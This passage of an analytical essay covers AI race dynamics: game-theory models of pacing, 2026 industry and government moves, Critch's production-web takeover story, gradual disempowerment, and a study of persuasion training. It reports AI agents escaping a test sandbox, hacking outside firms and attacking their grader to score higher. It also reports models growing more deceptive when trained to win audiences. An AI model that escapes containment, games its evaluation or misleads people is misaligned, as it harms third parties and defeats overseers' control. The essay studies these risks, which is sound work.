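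Tan's model is the most pessimistic, since even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't restrain anyone. Suppose an AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the loser. Deploying it costs 8 and works with a probability of 80 percent. If it fails, both sides lose 100. The leader therefore expects 0.8V − 20 − 8 and the follower expects −20. The expected loss of 20 is the same for both, so each side prefers to go first whenever V is above 10. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 35. Between 10 and 35, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides rush to deploy even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody did. Doubling the loss to 200 raises the upper limit of this region to 60 and leaves the lower one at 10.

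The loss cancels because Tan compares the leader's payoff with a follower's, and there is a follower only if the other side deploys. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, a player would compare the leader's payoff with 0 and hold back until V reached 35. Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff works this way, so greater danger does deter a first strike. The suicide region therefore describes the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt and is little evidence of whether a good one exists. Tan roughly agrees that the RAND model covers the time before a race begins, while his covers a race under way, in which the rival rushes by default.

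Tan thinks a "warning shot", a disaster that falls short of extinction, wouldn't slow anyone down, because the winner would still take everything. But in the threshold model, such a disaster could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it raised both sides' estimate of q from 5 to 15 percent.

Tan does see ways out. A penalty that falls only on the deployer would not cancel out, nor would a rule that gives the loser part of the prize. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives about 42 percent of V.

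### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

In most of these models, each side makes one decision and can't change it. But AI companies can speed up, slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that do this continuously, and asks when they would hold back without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm caused it.

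Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they stay exactly on the safety threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) and no disaster happens.

The general model lets the hazard increase as the leader pulls further away from the threshold. It is easier to see what is going on if the hazard is constant. Let α be 2, β be 1 and g be 0.5. To give these numbers some meaning, let one unit of time be ten years, so that profits grow at about 10 percent a year if both firms race and 5 percent if both pace. The hazard then determines which behavior can be an equilibrium:

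| Hazard | As a yearly rate | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 5% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1.0 | Above 10% | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β). Racing together adds 0.5 to the firms' profit growth but exposes their profits to the hazard. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms gain from this, and either would abandon a plan to pace forever. They are then in something like a Deadlock, although the race endangers everyone else. A hazard of 0.25 means a 22 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and disaster is eventually certain if the race never stops.

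The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead, at the safety threshold, and facing a rival that will race no matter what. Racing instead of pacing raises the growth of the firm's own profits by 1.0, since the rival's progress is the same either way. If the hazard is above 1.0, even this firm does better to slow down until the rival catches up, so both firms always racing at full speed can't be an equilibrium.

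Between the cutoffs, the firms are in the position of Rousseau's hunters. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, where the hazard grows with distance, a leading firm considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, the danger is over. If the rival keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, so the leader races.

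In this middle region, a threat like the fish farmers' can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever. Tan's players can't influence each other this way.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g were 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. But the racing equilibrium might remain even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could. When the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises steadily above it, racing is always stable in a range of low-risk cases.

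How early the firms start also matters. Suppose they are level with each other but already above the threshold, the hazard is 0.75, and they discount future profits at a rate of 3 (30 percent a year). By the paper's formulas, they would stop and wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about ten months. If they were further above the threshold, both would keep racing, because waiting would mean months of danger without growth. They would wait longer if the hazard were greater. At 1.5, they would wait for up to about two years and three months.

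### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between the time a firm develops a capability and the time it deploys it. The capability becomes visible to rivals, earns profits and creates danger only once it is deployed. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race in secret for a time L and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival will race as soon as it finds out, but it can't catch up with a firm already going at full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster happens.

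If the hazard is too low for pacing in the open, no lag makes it possible. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the danger. In the middle region there is a longest lag that pacing can tolerate. With the same discount rate of 3, the formula gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag | With a ten-year unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months |
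| 0.75 | 0.27 | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |

The unit of time and the rates are only illustrative, so these numbers don't estimate how much secrecy the real industry can tolerate. The more useful result is that the smaller the danger looks, the sooner rivals must be able to see what a firm has built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from letting outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, follow their internal work.

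Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows that faster detection can also do harm. In its model, a firm that stops can never start again, and each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, as would be the case if the rival were convinced that the danger is negligible. In the paper's main example, the technology is so dangerous that two firms that trusted each other would both stop immediately. Suppose the model's time unit is one year and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival willing to stop will soon follow.

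### Two firms and a shared disaster

The pacing model has only two firms. A third developer that didn't take part could push the frontier past the threshold by itself, and the other two would then give up growth without gaining any safety. *Racing to Ruin* argues that its result for perfect observation extends to more firms, since each can see the others stop in turn, but this reasoning hardly applies to firms that hide their work or enter late.

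Both firms also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Real developers disagree about this at least as much as they disagree about q, and a developer that believes the threshold is far above its models will see no reason to slow down. The version with a lag also relies on the assumption that a hidden model is harmless until the firm deploys it, which is doubtful for systems that can act inside a company's own network.

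Finally, the model assumes that a disaster wipes out both firms' profits and does nothing else to them. This makes pacing look too easy for accidents that would hurt the public but leave the companies in business, because such accidents wouldn't restrain a firm that cares only about profit. It makes pacing look too hard if the people in charge also care about everyone else the disaster would hit.

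## How AI companies and governments have acted

To judge whether competition prevents restraint, what companies and governments do when they have something to lose by holding back is better evidence than what they say. Any company can say that it would slow down if its rivals did. By December 2026, there had been many calls to slow down and several promises to do so, but few cases in which a developer had slowed down.

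### Promises made before the race was close

In 2018, OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory with no products to sell. In its charter that year, it warned of late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any project that shared its values and cared about safety, and to start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

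Such a promise could make a race safer, because a leader that doesn't fear being overtaken has less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to help, and the charter doesn't cover what to do when two companies are about equally close. OpenAI has not publicly applied the clause to anyone, although by September 2026 *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game".

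In a policy adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards. It could have made the same argument in 2023, when the models were too weak for the promise to require a pause soon.

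Four months later Anthropic took up a conditional version. On June 4 it became the first leading developer to call openly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”*, an article on the Chinese news site ifeng that relayed an Axios report (凤凰网, 2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, the same month.

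Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also improve safety. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that rivals can copy without giving up much, such as publishing risk assessments. They would give up much more by copying a slowdown.

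### An escape and a letter

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment and reached the internet. The agents hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

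A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, explaining that no company or country wants to do so alone.

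The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by August 2, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, so the letter had support from company leaders as well as employees.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That would be a good reason in a stag hunt, though not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. News reports have mostly called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but they often describe something closer to a stag hunt. For example, Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that neither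 OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

### Amodei's two plans

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

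He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Each company alone |
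| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' help |
| Seek agreement with authoritarian governments | The US and other democracies |

Anthropic committed only to the step it could take alone, which was to have evaluators work inside the company. This doesn't slow Anthropic down, but it could still matter because the evaluators can check whether the company is keeping later promises. Bank supervisors provide a precedent, since they work alongside bank staff. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

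According to Martin, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with the essay's author within 24 hours of its publication. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. AI stocks fell that week, which suggests that some investors thought the companies might be serious. President Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*.

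Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

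Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that this plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. The difference from September is not surprising, because a rival can endorse a general call for restraint without changing anything, whereas a law would bind it. The law's prospects are also uncertain. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

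### The White House Accord

Between Amodei's essays, the White House brokered an agreement among AI companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The accord's four voluntary commitments center on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

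At first the commitments had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
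| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are meant partly to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access occurred at Hugging Face. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments limits how fast a company may develop new models.

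A company that hires an auditor by itself may worry about the cost and the delay, but if a common deadline leads all six to hire one in the same month, none falls behind the others. A government can therefore help rivals act together without forcing them, though it has so far done this only for steps that burden companies much less than slowing down would.

### China and models anyone can download

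No Chinese company signed the accord. Open Magazine reports that China promotes international cooperation on AI and rejects the idea that AI governance is a contest others must stop it from winning. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation. The White House has since taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These moves make it easier to talk, but none obliges China or a Chinese company to slow down if the Americans do.

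Chinese companies also lead in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can't recall such a model after releasing it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3, 2026, the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Ergo, was about six months behind, and its developer, Amazon, didn't sign the accord either. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

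These gaps are short compared with the time Amodei hopes to gain. Suppose the leading American companies halved their speed while a rival three months behind kept going at full speed. After six months, the leaders would have made three months of progress and the rival six, so the rival would have caught up. A rival seven months behind would catch up in 14 months. But the leaders would need two years at half speed to gain one extra year for safety research.

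This calculation may be too pessimistic. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is longer. Followers also learn from leaders. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. If open-weight developers depend heavily on this, they would slow down too if the leading companies did. Nobody knows how much progress they would still make.

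Anthropic's policy is to keep democracies well ahead of China in AI. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, it argued that democracies must lead and should not squander their substantial advantage in computing power. Amodei's September plan accordingly included both talks with China and continued controls on exports to it. A bigger lead gives the American companies more room to be careful, as it does for the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*. But it may also make an agreement less attractive to China, which would be promising to slow down while behind and unable to buy the best chips.

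### What changed besides the statements

The events of 2026 that altered what a developer did, or may soon do so, are fewer than the statements:

| Event | Who decided | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped | OpenAI | Part of its development |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks | US government, through export controls | Use of the models |
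| OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers | US officials | Release |
| Anthropic admitted outside evaluators | Anthropic | Nothing directly |
| Six companies agreed to hire auditors | The companies and the White House | Nothing directly |

The two government interventions that Fortune (2026) describes show that a state can quickly hold back even the most successful developers. But they dealt with particular models and came before the companies' own September calls to slow down.

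OpenAI's pause is the clearest case of a company slowing its own development. It followed an accident in the company's own systems, so OpenAI had a reason to stop regardless of what its rivals did. The pause was also partial, affecting parts of the company's most advanced development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On September 3, about six weeks after disclosing the breach, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Gibson reported later that month that OpenAI had just delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards. Axios had already reported the release, which is hard to reconcile with Gibson's account, so the delay is poor evidence of restraint.

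Around the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI could respond by slowing down immediately or by waiting until its rivals agreed to slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept releasing stronger models that autumn, and Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19.

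### A trap, a bid for protection or a choice

Many of the people involved say they are in a trap and want help getting out. This explains why staff at competing companies signed the same letter, why Anthropic replaced a promise to stop by itself with a call for everyone to be able to stop, and why the companies accepted common deadlines within months. The companies are also under financial pressure. About 40 percent of the value of the US stock market is tied to the prospects of AI, according to ifeng's account of the Axios report. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong reason not to announce a slowdown.

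If AI companies are trapped in a race, they could do more to show it by publishing a draft pledge that sets a speed limit and a way to check compliance. Like the fish farmers' contract, it would take effect only once everyone had signed. Competition law may partly explain why they haven't, since Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. That might keep companies from signing a pact in private, but it hardly justifies their not saying in detail what they would sign.

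David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has a less flattering explanation. Axios reported in December that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favor. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it called for pacing, and it had already let in the evaluators that the law would require every company to admit. Complying with rules also takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. In *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) said of the employees' letter that regulation would raise the barrier to building advanced AI and help the biggest companies keep their position, but that the signatories were describing a genuine collective problem.

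Other facts weigh against this charge. Amodei's proposed limits would fall on Anthropic's own most advanced work, and senior people at competitors that were behind Anthropic also asked for a way to slow down. Banning open-weight models would be the most direct way to eliminate cheap competitors, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. A rule can also protect large companies and still reduce the danger. Economic models of AI races differ on whether a more concentrated industry would be safer.

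Karpf agrees that companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce terrible outcomes, and he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the direction of Anthropic, the company in the lead. He objects to who would set the pace, not to slowing down, so his argument supports public rules.

On the harshest reading, the companies chose this race and could leave it. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers pointed to the dropped commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000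 signatures by November 24.

This reading fits the timing of several events. Anthropic gave up its promise when keeping it might soon have become expensive, and it called for a way to pause in the same month that it released a stronger model and prepared to sell shares. Its founders chose to enter the race because they believed they could lower the overall risk by taking part, and Amodei still defends that judgment. Martin also finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that someone will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. People who believe that are likely to overlook chances to stop.

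But the race would not end if Anthropic left it. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers could carry on, and some of Anthropic's staff and customers would probably move to them. How much safer everyone would be depends on how far the others slowed down in response. No leading company has slowed down for long while its rivals kept going, so the events of 2026 can't settle this. They do show that competition makes companies reluctant to hold back alone, though a company with a comfortable lead might still be able to hold back somewhat.

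## Competition among AI systems that each obey their owners

Even if the companies do slow down and use the time to learn how to build AI that reliably does what its owner intends, the owners would still be competing with one another. If each of the thousand fish farmers had such an AI to run the farm, each AI might switch off its owner's filter to save money, and the lake would fill with waste even though every AI had obeyed. Alternatively, the AIs might foresee this, warn their owners and draft a contract for all thousand to sign. Researchers disagree about which outcome is more likely in a world full of obedient AI.

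### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells the gloomier story on a global scale in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with several companies selling software that studies a firm's cash flow, work and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle conflicts without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

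The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Construction companies, utilities, materials suppliers and robotic factories gradually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One firm adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages, and everyone enjoys plentiful, cheap goods.

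Banks are too slow for the web, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Suing the companies for harm is hard while consumers are getting such bargains. By the time people agree that something is badly wrong, they depend on the factories, which are also well defended. The firms no longer need to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

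Critch then changes who does what in the story, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues even if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter which participant carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch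 with the concept, says that the structure of a market, such as its monopolies, regulations and unions, explains such a process better than the choices of particular firms do.

Fixing or shutting down one AI may therefore achieve little, because a competitor will take its place. Critch would like every AI to have a strong preference against pushing humans aside, but he would also reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

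### Would obedient machines warn their owners?

Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, asked Critch why the shareholders in the story end up dead if each firm's AI works for them. He argued that an obedient automated chief executive could trade as fast as any other and still give the shareholders the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. It would also explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano suspected that the machines in the story weren't aligned at all, and Critch does write that the companies' true objectives were opaque products of training for productive business.

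Critch answered that the boards would have given up their chance to hear the warning. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without meeting. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none manages to arrange this, partly because of antitrust law. Christiano considers a machine that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want a standard case of misalignment.

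So they disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and worries that small errors will compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but the meetings were meant to correct them.

The more important disagreement is about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people. Christiano thinks the cost is tiny. Suppose investors on average save and reinvest 99 percent of their income, while one investor saves only 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate s, the investor keeps a fraction 10,000^(s/0.99 − 1) of the original share:

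| Saving rate | Fraction of original share kept |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |

The first row favors Christiano's argument even more than his own estimate does. The last one shows how Critch could be right. Waiting for a board's approval slows growth just as spending does. A firm that loses a few percent of its growth rate to such meetings can keep holding them and remain important, but one that grows at half its rivals' rate will eventually be insignificant beside them. Neither man had evidence of how large the loss would be. It would probably increase as machines got faster, because a day's delay matters more when rivals can do a month's work in that day.

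But a falling share isn't necessarily a disaster, since the investor in the last row still ends up about 100 times as rich as before. The danger is that stronger rivals might take what weaker ones have, so Christiano thought the most obvious harm from such competition would come from war and insecure property. He wanted to know what treaties people, or machines acting for them, would try to arrange to prevent that harm.

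Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, thought governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's roughly $130 trillion in output, and China produced over $14 trillion. These powers were few enough to bargain, and they could accept large losses and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman expected them to act if their AI advisers told them honestly that they and everyone else were about to die. He conceded that this might fail if AI let small firms or countries catch up with the great powers before they could respond. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single AI.

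Christiano and Critch both thought better bargaining would help. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AIs would face a problem very similar to the one people face, so he saw more value in studying existing institutions than in most technical work on cooperation between machines. Critch wanted more researchers to do that technical work because he expected companies to pay for alignment anyway.

How much a warning would help depends on the game. It might be nearly enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma like the fish farmers', the AIs would also have to arrange a contract with a penalty, and their owners would have to be willing to sign it.

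### When institutions no longer need people

In Critch's story, companies stop serving people once they no longer need them, as Alexander also argued about markets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to states and culture. It argues that markets, states and culture have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen how these systems behave when they don't need people.

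In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and labor's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. People earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing coffee, and their customers can buy it because they do useful work too. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do others. If AI took over nearly all mental work, workers would lose their wages and therefore most of their influence as customers. They would also lose the leverage they get from striking. People might still live well on investments or a basic income while a growing part of the economy served purposes other than meeting their needs. Or machines might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

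States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This dependence gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also limited what they could do, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway grew rich on oil and has remained a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

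Culture is the least familiar case. Ideas have had to spread through human minds, so ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AIs that write, select and pass on ideas would remove this limit. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, these became training data, and a few lines of instruction can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This did little harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

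These changes can all happen while every AI does what its owner asks. A company replaces staff with AI to keep up with its rivals, and a ministry automates to save money. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AIs isn't enough.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed this happening could struggle to stop it, because companies profiting from automation would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The state could tax those companies and share out the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so they would have the same problem with the state that they had in the economy.

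This reply may underrate motives other than need. Governments already support many people who will never work again, such as pensioners and the severely disabled. But they do so in societies where most voters work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well such commitments would hold up if hardly anyone's work were needed.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that worsens the trend but omits feedback that would slow it. Societies in such scenarios slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real ones contain movements, conflicts and sudden changes of mind. People also react to what they expect. A rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could similarly cause an upheaval before AI itself does.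 Jedlička therefore expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance and automated policing to make protest less effective. They also fear that countries that restrained AI would fall behind those that didn't. If they are right, resistance has its best chance early, while a strike can still stop production and governments still need people to carry out their orders.

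Their proposals include measuring how many decisions AI makes, taxing its profits, requiring human oversight and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They consider limits on AI's influence mostly stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Training an AI to win over an audience

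In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this worry, namely whether training an AI to beat a competitor makes it less honest. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

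Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each read two messages about the same thing from the model being trained, wrote down some thoughts and chose one. El and Zou kept the message most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts.

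They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version, so that 50 percent of the vote would be a tie, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Vote share above 50% (points) | Type of harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
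| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
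| | | Encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common after training in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, a post about a bombing in Pakistan gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose 188.6 percent, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024.

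The paper's summary exaggerates how closely success and deception went together. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent, less than the variation between repeated checks. The summary's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

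El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent on average, and populism by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The rise in populism is therefore the most consistent result, but populism is the least clear example of misalignment because it can express what voters really think.

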